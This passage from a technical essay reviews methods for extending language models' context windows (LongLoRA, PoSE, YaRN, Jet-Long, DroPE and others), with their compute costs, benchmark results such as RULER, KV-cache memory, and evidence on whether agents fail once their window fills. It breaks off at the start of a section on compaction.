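If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B is 4,096 by r and A is r by 4,096. With r = 8, B and A together have 65,536 trainable numbers, instead of the 16.8 million in W.

Plain LoRA does badly when the context window is extended a long way. When Chen, Qian and colleagues took Llama 2 7B from 4,096 tokens to 32,768, plain LoRA gave a perplexity of 11.44 on a collection of books, against 8.08 for full fine-tuning. Larger LoRA matrices did not help, and a rank of 256 gave 11.98. Perplexity fell when they also trained two small parts of the network that LoRA normally freezes. The embedding layer, with under 2% of the parameters, turns each token into the vector the network starts from. The normalisation layers, with 0.004%, rescale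 the vectors between steps. Training the normalisation layers as well lowered perplexity to 10.49, training the embeddings instead lowered it to 8.29, and training both lowered it to 8.12. It isn't obvious why the embeddings matter so much.

LoRA saves memory but leaves the attention computation as large as before. LongLoRA's other ingredient, shifted sparse attention, reduces that computation during training. For a text of 8,192 tokens it works as follows:

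1. Cut the text into four groups of 2,048 tokens. In half of the attention heads (the parallel copies of the attention calculation inside each layer), each token attends only to its own group.
2. In the other half, move the boundaries by 1,024 tokens, so that one group runs from token 1,025 to token 3,072 and the next starts at 3,073. The first and last 1,024 tokens of the text share a group.
3. Combine the outputs of all the heads as usual and pass them to the next layer.
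4. When training ends, switch the model back to full attention.

Each layer now makes 4 × 2,048² comparisons instead of 8,192², a quarter as many. The overlapping groups let information cross the boundaries. For example, token 3,000 has no direct access to token 100, but information can pass from token 100 to token 1,500 in one layer, then from token 1,500 to token 3,000 through a shifted group in the next.

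The shift is necessary. Perplexity at 32,768 tokens was 9.47 with unshifted groups only, 8.08 with the shift, and 8.04 with full attention throughout. Other published sparse patterns did worse when the researchers tested the models with full attention, with one giving a perplexity of 24. Chen, Qian and colleagues suspect that their pattern works because it resembles the short-range attention of the original training.

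With both changes, one machine with eight A100s could extend the context window of Llama 2 7B from 4,096 tokens to 100,000, that of the 13B model to 65,536, and that of the 70B model to 32,768. The published training times, given in hours per 1,000 steps on all eight GPUs, cover only the 7B model at up to 65,536 tokens.

| Method | 8,192 tokens | 16,384 | 32,768 | 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 7.4 | 16.3 | 39.8 | out of memory |
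| Plain LoRA | 6.0 | 14.0 | 36.5 | 92.5 |
| LongLoRA | 5.2 | 11.3 | 24.6 | 52.4 |

At a context length of 8,192 tokens, LongLoRA saves only a couple of hours of training. At 65,536 tokens, it finishes in a little over two days, while plain LoRA takes almost four and full fine-tuning doesn't run.

LongLoRA's loss in quality looks small at the window lengths where it could be compared with full fine-tuning. On mathematics papers, with a window of 8,192 tokens, LongLoRA's 7B model had a perplexity of 2.72, against 2.66 for the fully fine-tuned one, and the 13B figures were 2.60 and 2.53. There is no such comparison for the longest windows. The 100,000-token model's perplexity fell from 3.36 with 2,048 tokens of context to 2.52 with 100,000, so it made some use of the extra text, but most of the improvement came by 16,384 tokens, where perplexity was 2.60. It was also slightly worse on short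 text than the model LongLoRA extended only to 8,192 tokens.

Turning an extended model into an assistant takes further training. Chen, Qian and colleagues found that their extended models predicted text well but had limited ability to chat, so they trained them on 12,000 question-and-answer pairs, 9,000 of them about long documents. This took about four hours on the same machine. A 7B model trained this way, with a 16,384-token window, averaged 36.8 on LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks such as question answering, summarising and completing code. Llama 2's own chat version scored 31.0 and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 44.0.

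### Short text with skipped positions

LongLoRA still has to process every token of every long text. *PoSE* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by training on short text with altered position numbers. RoPE's signal depends on the difference between two positions, so training can cover a distance of 10,000 without 10,000 tokens in between.

Suppose the native window is 2,048 tokens and the target is 16,384. PoSE cuts a 2,048-token example in two at a random point, say after token 800. The first piece keeps positions 0 to 799, and the positions in the second skip ahead by a random amount between 0 and 14,336. If the skip is 9,000, the second piece's 1,248 tokens get positions 9,800 to 11,047. Distances between tokens are then short within each piece and 9,001 to 11,047 across the two pieces. The cut and the skip change with every example, so training as a whole covers every distance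 up to 16,383. PoSE also applies position interpolation (or YaRN), as usual.

Keeping each piece continuous matters. An older scheme that scatters all 2,048 tokens over random positions covers the distances faster but breaks up the text's local structure. On government reports at 16,384 tokens, Zhu and colleagues measured a perplexity of 15.2 for the older scheme, 4.60 for PoSE and 4.59 for full-length fine-tuning. On mathematical documents, PoSE was slightly worse than full-length training, at 2.60 against 2.53. Models trained with PoSE also found a hidden passkey at least 90% of the time throughout windows of 16,384 and 32,768 tokens.

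PoSE's 1,000 steps of 64 examples come to 131 million tokens, roughly a thirteenth of what Peng and colleagues used for the first 400 steps of their Llama 2 run. Each token also takes less compute because the sequences are short. Zhu and colleagues used eight V100s, which are a generation older than the A100 and could not handle full-length training at 32,768 tokens.

They also extended LLaMA's context from 2,048 tokens to 128K, 64 times its original length, but at that length the method that saves training compute falls short. Their best 128K model used YaRN's scaling. On twenty long books from Project Gutenberg, its perplexity rose from 9.3 with 32K of context to 11.3 with 128K, and on a second collection it rose from 10.6 to 13.8. Perplexity should fall as a model sees more text, so this model could process a long text but did not benefit from the extra context. With plain interpolation,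 perplexity at 128K reached 31 on the first collection and 71 on the second.

*EndPrompt* (2026) takes the idea to an extreme. It keeps the short text in one piece at its normal positions and appends a brief phrase, in one variant just "End.", at the last positions of the target window. With 8,000 tokens of text, a ten-token phrase and a target of 65,536, the model trains on distances up to 7,999 and from 57,527 to 65,535, but none in between. The argument is that, after interpolation, attention scores change slowly with distance, and the same weights produce the scores at every distance. Training at both ends of the range therefore leaves little room for erratic scores in the middle. The theory establishes that scores tend to vary smoothly, but does not guarantee it.

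The test extended Llama 3 8B's context window from 8K to 64K tokens by training it on a billion tokens, using one machine with eight A800s (Nvidia's version of the A100 for the Chinese market). On RULER, 13 synthetic tasks such as finding scattered facts and tracking variables, the model averaged 76.03 over lengths from 4K to 64K. LongLoRA averaged 72.95 and full-length fine-tuning 69.23. Training used 36.5 GB of memory instead of 76 GB and ran 1.41 times as fast as full-length fine-tuning.

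It would be surprising if a model trained only on short texts did better than one trained on long texts, and there are reasons for doubt. In a separate comparison in *EndPrompt*, ordinary PoSE scored 78.91 on RULER, higher than the new method. The LongBench scores for LongLoRA, full-length fine-tuning and a third baseline differ from one another by exactly one or two points in each of six categories, which would be very unlikely if the runs were independent. A more cautious reading, which PoSE's results at 16,384 tokens also support, is that training on short text with altered positions works about as well as training on full-length text when the context window is extended about eightfold.

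### Llama 3 in twelve days

Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024 with a window of 8K tokens, which many users found disappointingly short. Twelve days later, *Extending Llama-3's Context Ten-Fold Overnight* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2024) described a version of the 8B chat model with an 80K window. The paper compared it with a 262K version that someone else had already put online.

Their recipe was short. They raised the RoPE base from 500,000 to 200 million and trained LoRA matrices with r = 32, plus the embedding layer, on a copy of the model with its weights compressed to save memory (a variant called QLoRA). The training set had about 20,000 examples, in three parts:

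- 3,500 long ones, which GPT-4 wrote from books and papers of 64K to 80K tokens. Some ask about a single detail, some require combining several details, and some ask for a biography of a book's main character.
- 12,000 from LongLoRA's question-and-answer set, none longer than 16K.
- 5,000 random pieces of ordinary web-scale training text, to keep the model from forgetting what it knew.

One pass through this data took eight hours on a machine with eight A800 GPUs. Zhang and colleagues credit most of the result to the 3,500 synthetic examples, and conclude that models have a largely underestimated capacity for longer text, which a little training can bring out. If they are right, a developer who trains a model only on short text is mostly hiding an ability the model already has, rather than failing to give it one. The experiment doesn't quite isolate the effect of the synthetic examples, though,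 because it has no run without them.

The resulting model found a planted sentence every time in texts of up to 80K tokens, and still did well between 80K and 128K. It could repeat the first topic of a conversation that covered 70 topics, whereas the original failed beyond about 9K tokens. On questions about books cut to 80K tokens, it scored 30.92, while the original, which was given only 8K, scored 7.00.

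The extended model's score on the MMLU exam questions fell from 65.91 to 64.44, about as much as the 262K version's did. Its LongBench average rose from 43.20 to 47.19, but its code completion score dropped from 53.24 to 51.95. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding more code to the training set, which someone building a coding agent would want to do and should not find very difficult.

### Stretching without training

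Perplexity can hide a model's failure to use distant text, because predicting the next word rarely depends on something many pages earlier. YaRN without any fine-tuning had a reasonable perplexity at sixteen times the native window, but this doesn't show that training is unnecessary. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) compared untrained YaRN, at up to twice the native length, with the same model reading only the last part of the text that fit in its native window. The two behaved almost identically. Both kept a steady perplexity, and neither could find a fact placed far back.

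Gelberg and colleagues trace the failure, which they call inevitable, to the slow arrows. Attention heads that match tokens by content rely mostly on those, while heads that look for, say, the previous token rely on fast ones. Any method that keeps the slow arrows within their familiar range must slow them further, which shifts attention between distant tokens.

Later results suggest that it is more a matter of degree. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jet-Long*, split each token's view of the text into two ranges. For the nearest 2,048 tokens the model uses its original positions, so word order and local copying stay as they were. For everything further back it uses coarse positions, which it finds by dividing each position by a whole number G and rounding down:

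G = max(1, ⌈l / L⌉)

where l is the current length of the text, L is the native window and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With a native window of 8,192 and a text of 60,000 tokens, G is 8, so tokens 40,000 to 40,007 all share position 5,000. They remain separate tokens with their own keys and values, and only their position label is blurred. Interpolation would give them fractional positions, but here every position is a whole number from the range the model trained on. Up to the native length G equals 1, and the model behaves exactly as its developer released it. Jet-Long thus avoids the loss on short text that comes with most trained extensions.

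As with dynamic scaling, the method's stored keys go out of date when G changes. Tang and colleagues therefore store the keys at their original positions and rotate each one by the missing angle when it is used. This needs custom GPU code, which they have published. With that code, the method reads long prompts at 83 to 88% of the speed of a leading attention program and generates text about as fast as that program. Without it, generation drops to a fifth of that speed or less.

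The RULER scores are for Llama 3 8B (the version without chat training), starting from its native 8K window. None of the models had any extra training.

| Length | Unmodified | YaRN | Self-Extend | Jet-Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | 0.0 | 31.9 | 58.3 | 57.6 |
| 96K | 0.0 | 26.2 | 47.9 | 52.4 |
| 128K | 0.0 | 12.2 | 31.9 | 43.9 |

Self-Extend, an earlier method, uses the same two ranges but a fixed group size. Both methods work far better than leaving the model unmodified, and both get worse as the window is stretched further. Models with a longer native window do better. Qwen3 8B, which has a native window of 32K, averaged 86.7 over lengths from 4K to 128K with Jet-Long and 73.1 without it. A larger Qwen3 model with a native window of 256K scored 64.0 at a million tokens, compared with 26.8 for the unmodified model.

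For a model with 4,096 native tokens, the table is the more relevant result, though a modest one. Reaching 128K would require stretching the window 32 times, twice the largest stretch in these tests. Tang and colleagues also report no matched comparison with methods that involve training, and they did not run their models as agents. Still, an outsider can try the method without paying for training, and a window of about 32K would already change what a scaffold can do.

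### Removing the position signal, or compressing the past

If the position signal is what breaks at long range, one could remove it. A model without RoPE can still infer some order because each token attends only to earlier ones. But models trained without RoPE from the start learn more slowly. Early in training they attend almost evenly to all earlier tokens, and patterns such as attending to the previous token take a long time to form. Gelberg and colleagues' method, DroPE, therefore keeps RoPE for the main training, removes it afterwards, and continues training for a while at the original context length.

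After 20 billion tokens of recalibration, Llama 2 7B with DroPE averaged 26.1 on three long-text tasks. The original model averaged 20.0, YaRN without extra training averaged 19.1, and NTK-aware scaling without extra training averaged 21.9. DroPE scored highest on each task, but it scored only 12.9 on questions that require combining facts from several documents. SmolLM, a model with 360 million parameters, found a planted fact 75% of the time with DroPE and 48% of the time with YaRN.

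The method needs no long text and little memory, but it takes a lot of computation. By Chen, Qian and colleagues' operation counts, training on 20 billion tokens in 4,096-token pieces takes about four times the computation of YaRN's first 400 steps at 64K. Gelberg and colleagues put this training at 0.5% of Llama 2's pretraining, assuming Meta used 4 trillion tokens. Meta's paper gives 2 trillion, which makes it 1%. For someone who only wants a longer window, YaRN with training looks like the better choice.

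In *Stacked from One*, Han, Zhou and colleagues (2026) leave the context window short and compress the text that doesn't fit. Their system cuts the older text into chunks and runs each through the first few layers of the same model. It keeps only a fraction of the resulting keys and values, retaining more from the parts most similar to the user's question. The full model processes the recent text normally and attends to the compressed text through added attention layers. They trained the system on 20 billion tokens in pieces of 8,192, and its perplexity did not rise sharply at 128K tokens, although they tested only ten texts of that length. Compressing text by up to eight times discards detail, and an agent may not know in advance which file path or error code it will need again.

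### What it costs

Peng and colleagues state that YaRN needs less than about 0.1% of the original pretraining data. Their 64K version of Llama 2 is within that limit. It was fine-tuned for 400 steps, each with 64 sequences of 65,536 tokens, for a total of about 1.7 billion tokens, or 0.08% of the 2 trillion used in pretraining. The extra steps for the 128K version bring the total to 2.5 billion tokens, or 0.13%, slightly over the limit.

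The share of computation is higher than the share of tokens, because long sequences take more computation per token. Pretraining Llama 2 7B took 184,320 GPU-hours, also on A100s, according to Meta's paper. The table below compares the extensions with that figure. For LongLoRA, full fine-tuning and Llama 3, the GPU-hours are the published running times multiplied by eight, the number of GPUs.

| Extension | Tokens trained on | GPU-hours | Share of Llama 2 7B's pretraining hours |
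|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B to 32K | 2.1 billion | 318 | 0.17% |
| LongLoRA, Llama 2 7B to 32K | 2.1 billion | 197 | 0.11% |
| LongLoRA, Llama 2 7B to 64K | 4.2 billion | 419 | 0.23% |
| YaRN, Llama 2 7B to 128K | 2.5 billion | 384 (reported) | 0.21% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B to 80K | – | 64 | – |
| Jet-Long, any of the models tested | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reported figure for YaRN is plausible. Training on 2.5 billion tokens would take about 440 A100-hours at the speed of the plain LoRA run at 65,536 tokens. A smaller YaRN extension reportedly took 128 A100-hours.

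Other projects have used far more compute. Position interpolation reportedly took 640 A100-hours, Code Llama's long-context training 6,400, and Meta's own long-context version of Llama 2 64,000, which is about a third of what the 7B model's pretraining took. The last figure is more than a hundred times YaRN's. Some of the extra compute presumably improved how well the model uses long text, since stopping a model from producing nonsense at 32K doesn't take 64,000 GPU-hours.

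The YaRN run is almost a direct precedent for the release with a 4,096-token window, and a similar run would occupy a machine with eight A100s for two days. But nearly all of these measurements come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A dense model with 70 billion needs roughly ten times the computation per token, and the largest open-weight models don't fit on one such machine. For them, the cost of extending the window depends heavily on whether a method that needs no training is good enough.

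## How much of an extended window is usable

A model can accept 128K tokens and still make poor use of most of them. This is the strongest objection to calling a longer window cheap, because many of the low costs above are for models whose developers tested them mainly on perplexity and passkey retrieval, the task of finding a five-digit number hidden in a long text. An agent has to do more with its history, such as tell the current version of a file from several older ones and take into account that the same test has already failed four times.

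Harder tests support the objection for small Llama models from 2023. It is weaker for newer and larger models, but none of the evidence fully refutes it.

### What RULER measures

Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, designed the benchmark's 13 tasks to test more than passkey-style lookup. The tasks fall into four groups:

- Retrieval. The simplest task hides one sentence that assigns a number to a keyword in a pile of essays. Harder versions add decoy sentences with other keywords, or ask for several numbers at once.
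- Tracing. Lines such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2 lie far apart in the text, and the model has to name every variable that ends up with the value 12345.
- Aggregation. The model reads a long list of words and returns the most common ones, so no single passage contains the answer.
- Question answering. The passage with the answer sits among many others from the same collection.

Hsieh and colleagues ran 17 models on 500 examples of each task at each of six lengths, from 4K to 128K tokens. They set a pass mark of 85.6%, the average score of the unextended Llama 2 7B on 4K texts. A model's effective length is the longest text on which it still passes. These are some of the results:

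| Model | Claimed window | Effective length | Score at 4K | At 32K | At 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together (7B) | 32K | 4K | 88.2 | 63.0 | 0.0 |
| LongChat (7B) | 32K | under 4K | 84.7 | 59.3 | 0.0 |
| LongAlpaca (13B) | 32K | under 4K | 60.6 | 43.6 | 0.0 |
| LWM (7B) | 1M | under 4K | 82.3 | 69.1 | 65.0 |
| Gradient's Llama 3 (70B) | 1M | 16K | 95.1 | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 128K | 32K | 95.5 | 87.4 | 77.0 |
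| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1M | over 128K | 96.7 | 95.9 | 94.4 |

Nearly all of the models could find a single hidden sentence almost every time. All were advertised with windows of at least 32K tokens, but only ten of the 17 passed on the full set of tasks at that length, and only Gemini 1.5 Pro passed at 128K. The first three rows are Llama 2 models, including LongAlpaca from the LongLoRA project, that outside developers had extended from 4,096 tokens to 32K. By the pass mark, the extension did not increase their usable length.

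The pass mark makes the extended models look somewhat worse than they are. LongChat failed at 4K by less than a point, and Gradient's Llama 3 failed at 32K by 0.2 points. A score of 63% on 32K texts is poor, but an unextended Llama 2 scores zero at that length.

To see how models fail, Hsieh and colleagues examined Yi-34B, which has a claimed window of 200K tokens. It retrieved ordinary numbers almost perfectly, but sometimes returned only part of a 32-digit identifier once the text passed 128K. When decoys filled the whole text, its score at 256K fell by about 40 points, and it often returned a value stored near the right one. On one of the word-counting tasks at 128K, over 80% of its outputs copied the worked example from the start of the prompt.

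An agent's window contains many long identifiers and near-identical versions of the same file, so the first two failures would affect it. The copying might lead an agent to repeat an old action, but that is a guess. Hsieh and colleagues could not check whether their tasks predict performance on real ones, and they advise against preferring RULER to more realistic tests.

### YaRN on the harder test

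Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, ran the same test, RULER, on Llama 2 models extended with YaRN. They used the 64K and 128K versions published by Peng and colleagues, and made the 8K, 16K and 32K versions themselves with YaRN's 400-step recipe. They scored each version on 100 examples per task at each length and called the extension "somewhat effective". The table gives the 7B scores in percent.

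| Window | 4K text | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K (original) | 82.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8K | 82.9 | 58.6 | 0 | 0 | <1 | <1 |
| 16K | 79.5 | 58.0 | 37.8 | 0 | 0 | <1 |
| 32K | 74.6 | 59.9 | 51.7 | 31.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 64K | 79.4 | 64.7 | 59.3 | 53.0 | 22.5 | 0 |
| 128K | 77.6 | 66.3 | 55.2 | 43.9 | 38.3 | 12.9 |

The model in the bottom row found a hidden passkey 99.4% of the time in its developers' own test. On RULER it scores 12.9% at its full length, and the 13B version scores 16.3%. Both can do the tasks, since they score reasonably well at 4K, but they get worse as the text grows. Even at 8K, only twice the native window, no 7B version scores above 67%.

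Each version also scores lowest on texts that fill its window. On texts of 32K tokens, the version with a 64K window scores 53.0%, while the one with a 32K window scores only 31.7%. It is therefore better to extend the window to 64K even if only 32K tokens will be used. This doubles the number of training tokens, but the total is still small. In the turn budget from earlier, an agent using 32K tokens would see 31 turns instead of the three that fit in 4,096, but it would misread them fairly often.

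RULER was a side check in that project. Montgomery and colleagues mainly wanted a formula that predicts a model's score from its training compute C, the prompt length n and the window W:

score = [1 − exp(−A(C/C₀)^α)] · [1 − exp(−B(n/n₀)^β)] · σ(W − n)

The first two factors rise and then level off as compute and prompt length grow. The last factor, σ, drops from near 1 to near 0 when the prompt outgrows the window. (The paper prints n − W, which would make σ rise instead.) The other letters are constants, fitted separately for arithmetic, common-sense questions and translation. The experiments used 65,500 test items and prompts with up to 511 worked examples. The formula's average error was 1.0 points for arithmetic, 3.7 for common sense and 0.7 for translation.

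By their count, extending the 7B model to 128K raised C by only 0.16%, so in this formula a longer window changes almost nothing except the point at which the score collapses. The formula suits tasks in which the hundredth worked example mostly repeats the first ten, but not RULER, where two versions of the same model score 31.7% and 53.0% on texts that fit in both windows. RULER is probably the better guide to how an agent would perform, because the early turns of an agent's run often contain facts that appear nowhere else.

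### Cheap extension on real documents

Low-cost methods of extending the context window have improved since Llama 2. In *Flora*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) extended Llama 3 8B's window from 8K to 80K tokens with training data that no person or other model had to write. They joined short question-and-answer pairs into long texts and added an instruction that requires reading the whole text. For example, the model must answer only the questions that have no answer yet, or give the answer to the question two places after a given one. The dataset had just under 900 million tokens, and training took less than a day on 32 A100s.

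They tested the result on LongBench v2, a set of 503 multiple-choice questions about real texts of 8,000 to 2 million words. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 80K (Zhang and colleagues' overnight version) | 27.8 | 23.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128K (Meta's own extension) | 30.0 | 30.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, 80K (*Flora*) | 33.4 | 33.2 |
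| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.0 | 46.7 |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model | – | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, a reasoning model | – | 50.1 |

The overnight version found a planted sentence every time at up to 80K tokens but hardly does better than chance on these questions, which supports the objection. But Meta's own long-context model of the same size does only slightly better, despite far more training, and its 17-question gap with the *Flora* model could be luck. At 8 billion parameters, the model itself seems to limit performance more than the method used to extend its window does, and a larger reasoning model does much better.

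Extending the window still lowered scores on short tasks. The *Flora* model's average on five ordinary benchmarks fell from 46.4 to 42.4. Its score on HumanEval, a test of writing small programs, fell from 61.2 to 53.7, a loss that matters for someone building a coding agent. The other extended versions of Llama 3 that Chen, Tan and colleagues tested lost more.

### What developers spend

Large developers don't rely on a few hundred training steps. The survey by Tu and colleagues lists how many tokens the makers of mainstream models trained on in the extension phase:

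| Model | Window | Tokens in the extension phase |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-Lightning | to 64K | 20 billion |
| Hunyuan-Large | to 32K, then 256K | 20 billion |
| GLM-4.5 | 4K to 32K, then 128K | 100 billion |
| LongCat-Flash | 8K to 32K, then 128K | 100 billion |
| dots.llm1 | to 32K | 128 billion |
| Phi-4 | 4K to 16K | 250 billion |
| Llama 3 | 8K to 128K, in six stages | about 800 billion |

These budgets are 8 to 320 times the 2.5 billion tokens that YaRN used for its 128K model. At the speed of LongLoRA's plain LoRA run on 64K texts, training a 7B model on 20 billion tokens would take an eight-A100 machine about 18 days. Training on 100 billion tokens would take three months, and 800 billion would take two years. If an agent needs the larger budgets, a short native window is a more serious obstacle than it appears from the YaRN figures.

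The number of training tokens used to extend a context window bears little relation to the length gained. Microsoft's Phi-4 team used 250 billion tokens to reach 16K, while Hunyuan-Large's developers reached 256K with 20 billion. Developers also use this stage to improve mathematics, coding and reasoning, so part of the token budget doesn't go toward lengthening the window. Typically only 25 to 30% of the text is long, and the rest is included to preserve the model's performance on short text.

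The quality of the training data matters as well as the quantity. The Phi-4 team found that naturally long documents worked substantially better than short ones joined together. This may still be compatible with *Flora*, which used joined short pieces, because *Flora*'s texts come with questions that force the model to use distant parts, while Phi-4's comparison concerned ordinary next-token training. Outsiders can get long documents anyway, usually books, academic papers and whole code repositories.

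Llama 3.1 8B averages 90.6 on RULER over lengths from 4K to 64K, against 76.03 for *EndPrompt*'s billion-token extension of Llama 3 8B. The gap is considerable, but it isn't a clean measure of what the extra spending achieved, because Meta's model differs in more than its window.

### Trinity

The best public account of a recent extension is *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), from the American company Arcee AI. It describes three open-weight models that use only part of their parameters for each token. Nano uses 1 billion of its 6 billion parameters, Mini 3 billion of 26 billion, and Large 13 billion of 400 billion. The main training used sequences of 4,096 tokens for Nano and Mini, the same length as the window in the hypothetical release, and 8,192 for Large.

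The team built an extension set of 117 billion tokens in 35.6 million documents, about 1.2% of the text that Nano and Mini had trained on. To measure progress quickly, they used one RULER task, retrieval among decoys, at the target length.

| Model | Training length in the extension | Test length | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, early attempt | 128K | 128K | 0.38 |
| Nano, early attempt | 256K | 128K | 0.548 |
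| Nano, final | – | 128K | 0.864 |
| Mini, final | 128K | 128K | 0.888 |
| Large | 256K | 256K | 0.994 |
| Large | 256K | 512K | 0.976 |
| Large | 256K | 1M | 0.42 |

Sirovatka and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to extend. Large reached near-perfect retrieval at 256K and kept it at 512K, a length it never trained on. Hsieh and colleagues saw the same tendency in the Yi family, where the 34B model held up much better than the 6B one. However, part of the gap between the small and large models in the early Nano results came from untuned data and training settings. Better choices raised Nano's score from 0.548 to 0.864, close to Mini's.

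This matters for the model released with a 4,096-token window, because the models that would worry a developer most are large and capable, and these seem to need the least help to use a long text. However, they cost more to train per token. Arcee extended Large's context window on a cluster of 2,048 B300s, a recent Nvidia GPU, and had to spread each long text over several GPUs.

Trinity also weakens the idea that a model can be designed to resist extension. Nano and Mini use all four design choices that Bertsch and colleagues tested, and Large uses all but the 4,096-token training window. All three models still extended well enough to find a fact among decoys at 128K tokens or more.

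The likely reason is a difference in the layers that see the whole text. In Trinity these layers have no position encoding, so a longer text doesn't expose them to unfamiliar rotation angles. Only the layers with a short view use RoPE, and they need no change. The model recovered fastest when the team left those short-view layers alone. The team also extended the window to its full length in one step and saw no disadvantage, whereas most developers in Tu and colleagues' survey lengthened it gradually.

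Retrieval among decoys is one of RULER's 13 tasks, and it is the easiest kind. Arcee published no scores for tracing or aggregation at these lengths. The YaRN and overnight Llama models also had good retrieval results. The evidence that Trinity Large uses 512K tokens is better than the evidence for those models, but it too is limited to retrieval.

### Newer models still decline

Long training budgets have not stopped models from losing accuracy at longer contexts. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 35 models on questions about documents, 26 of them with both 32K and 128K tokens of context. All 26 were less accurate at 128K, with a median loss of 10.4 percentage points and a mean loss of 12.4.

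Much of the loss came from fabrication, in which a model answers a question about something that does not appear in the documents. Llama 3.3 70B did this 41.7% of the time at 32K and 53.9% at 128K. For GLM-4.5 Air, a smaller version of GLM-4.5, the rate rose from 3.4% to 12.4%, which is still far below the Llama model's rate at 32K. The differences between models are larger than the effect of length.

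The Llama 405B model ranked 12th at 32K and 17th at 128K, behind several much smaller models. This is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that context extension works better in larger models, and it suggests that Arcee's result depends on training and design as well as scale.

A fabrication is worse for an agent than a wrong answer on a quiz because the agent acts on it. It might try to edit a function that does not exist, for example, and then spend ten turns on the resulting error. Small error rates also add up over many steps. If each step of a 30-step task succeeds 90% of the time and the agent never corrects a mistake, it completes the task about 4% of the time. Real agents should do better than this because a failed command usually returns an error message, which helps them correct some mistakes. Even so, a ten-point drop in accuracy can matter more in an agent's loop than on a test.

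### The memory needed to run a long window

Extension is a one-off expense, but a long window also costs something every time the model runs. The stored keys and values of every token in the window, which engineers call the KV cache, take up memory. Its size per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value, and a key-value head is one set of keys and values, which several query heads may share. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128. With two bytes per number, that makes

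2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes

or 128 KiB per token. At 4,096 tokens the cache takes half a GiB. At 131,072 tokens it takes 16 GiB, about as much as the model's weights.

Memory use depends heavily on the model's design. Llama 2 7B has a separate key-value head for each of its 32 query heads, so it needs four times as much memory per token. In Trinity, three out of four layers keep only the latest 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, and the remaining quarter stores the whole text.

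| Model | Layers that store the whole text | Key-value heads | Memory per token | At 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 of 32 | 32 | 512 KiB | 64 GiB |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 of 32 | 8 | 128 KiB | 16 GiB |
| Trinity Mini | 8 of 32 | 4 | 16 KiB | 2 GiB |
| Trinity Large | 15 of 60 | 8 | 60 KiB | 7.5 GiB |

The short-view layers add less than 1 GiB to either Trinity figure, so Trinity Large needs about half as much memory for a 128K window as Llama 3.1 8B, although it has 50 times as many parameters. Running Trinity Large already requires hundreds of gigabytes of GPU memory for the weights.

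Memory could have been a fair obstacle in 2023, when one session of an extended Llama 2 7B needed 64 GiB and therefore an expensive data-centre GPU. It is a smaller obstacle now. With Llama 3.1 8B's weights compressed to four bits per number, the weights and a full 128K cache take about 21 billion bytes, which should just fit on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB. Running many agents at once takes more memory, because each needs its own cache for any text they don't share. Fifty sessions with full windows would need up to 800 GiB of cache. The memory needed at a given length doesn't depend on the model's native window, so a model released with a short window doesn't need more memory once someone extends it.

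### Does a full window make agents fail?

Question-and-answer tests show that models use long texts imperfectly, but they don't show that agents fail because their context windows are too short. That is hard to test because length and difficulty usually rise together. A run that reaches 100K tokens is probably on a harder task than one that ends at 10K. *LOCA-bench* (2026) separates the two by enlarging the agent's environment while keeping the task's instructions and logic the same. For example, a search through 20 records might become a search through 2,000. Only the amount of text that the agent collects through its tool calls grows.

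*FronTalk* (2026) tests models on web development in multi-turn conversations that can easily exceed 100K tokens. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the length fairly well. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 started with high pass rates, which fell sharply in later turns. On a subset of 12 conversations with 426 test cases, shrinking Claude Sonnet 4's window could improve its results on the same tasks, even with a strict limit of 10K tokens.

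This counts against the idea that a short window will hold an agent back. If a model does better with most of its history out of view, a scaffold builder may impose a short window on purpose. However, the finding covers only one 2025 model and a dozen conversations, and the 10K-token window is more than twice as long as a 4,096-token one. Every multi-turn setting also stayed well below the model's single-turn score, so the shorter window recovered only part of the lost performance.

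In *Vending-Bench* (2025), language models run a simulated vending-machine business over a long period. The best runs were profitable, but every model had bad runs, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest. Typically an agent misread its situation, for instance by treating an order as delivered before it had arrived, and then got stuck in irrelevant loops or gave up on the business. These breakdowns were, in the paper's words, "not directly related" to the context window filling up, since the models generally stagnated well after that point.

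The window may still be partly to blame despite the delay, because a fact can drop out of it long before the agent needs that fact, and the mistake would then show up late. But if lack of room were the main problem, trouble should start soon after the window filled, and these agents kept the business going for a good while longer. They were also early 2025 models, and newer ones complete much longer tasks. This suggests that the agents lacked a trained skill, which depends on training rather than on whether the developer ships a long or short window.

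## Agents that keep working after the window is full

An agent can keep working after its window fills, as the vending-machine agents did, if its scaffold frees space in the window. The usual method is compaction, in which a model replaces most of the history with a summary. Compaction doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone can add it to a downloaded model with a short program. If it works well in a 4,096-token window, outsiders don't need to extend the window.

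### How compaction works

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, describe the procedure for an agent with a window of C tokens and a history h of instructions, actions and results:

1. Run the ordinary agent loop and check the length of h after each turn.
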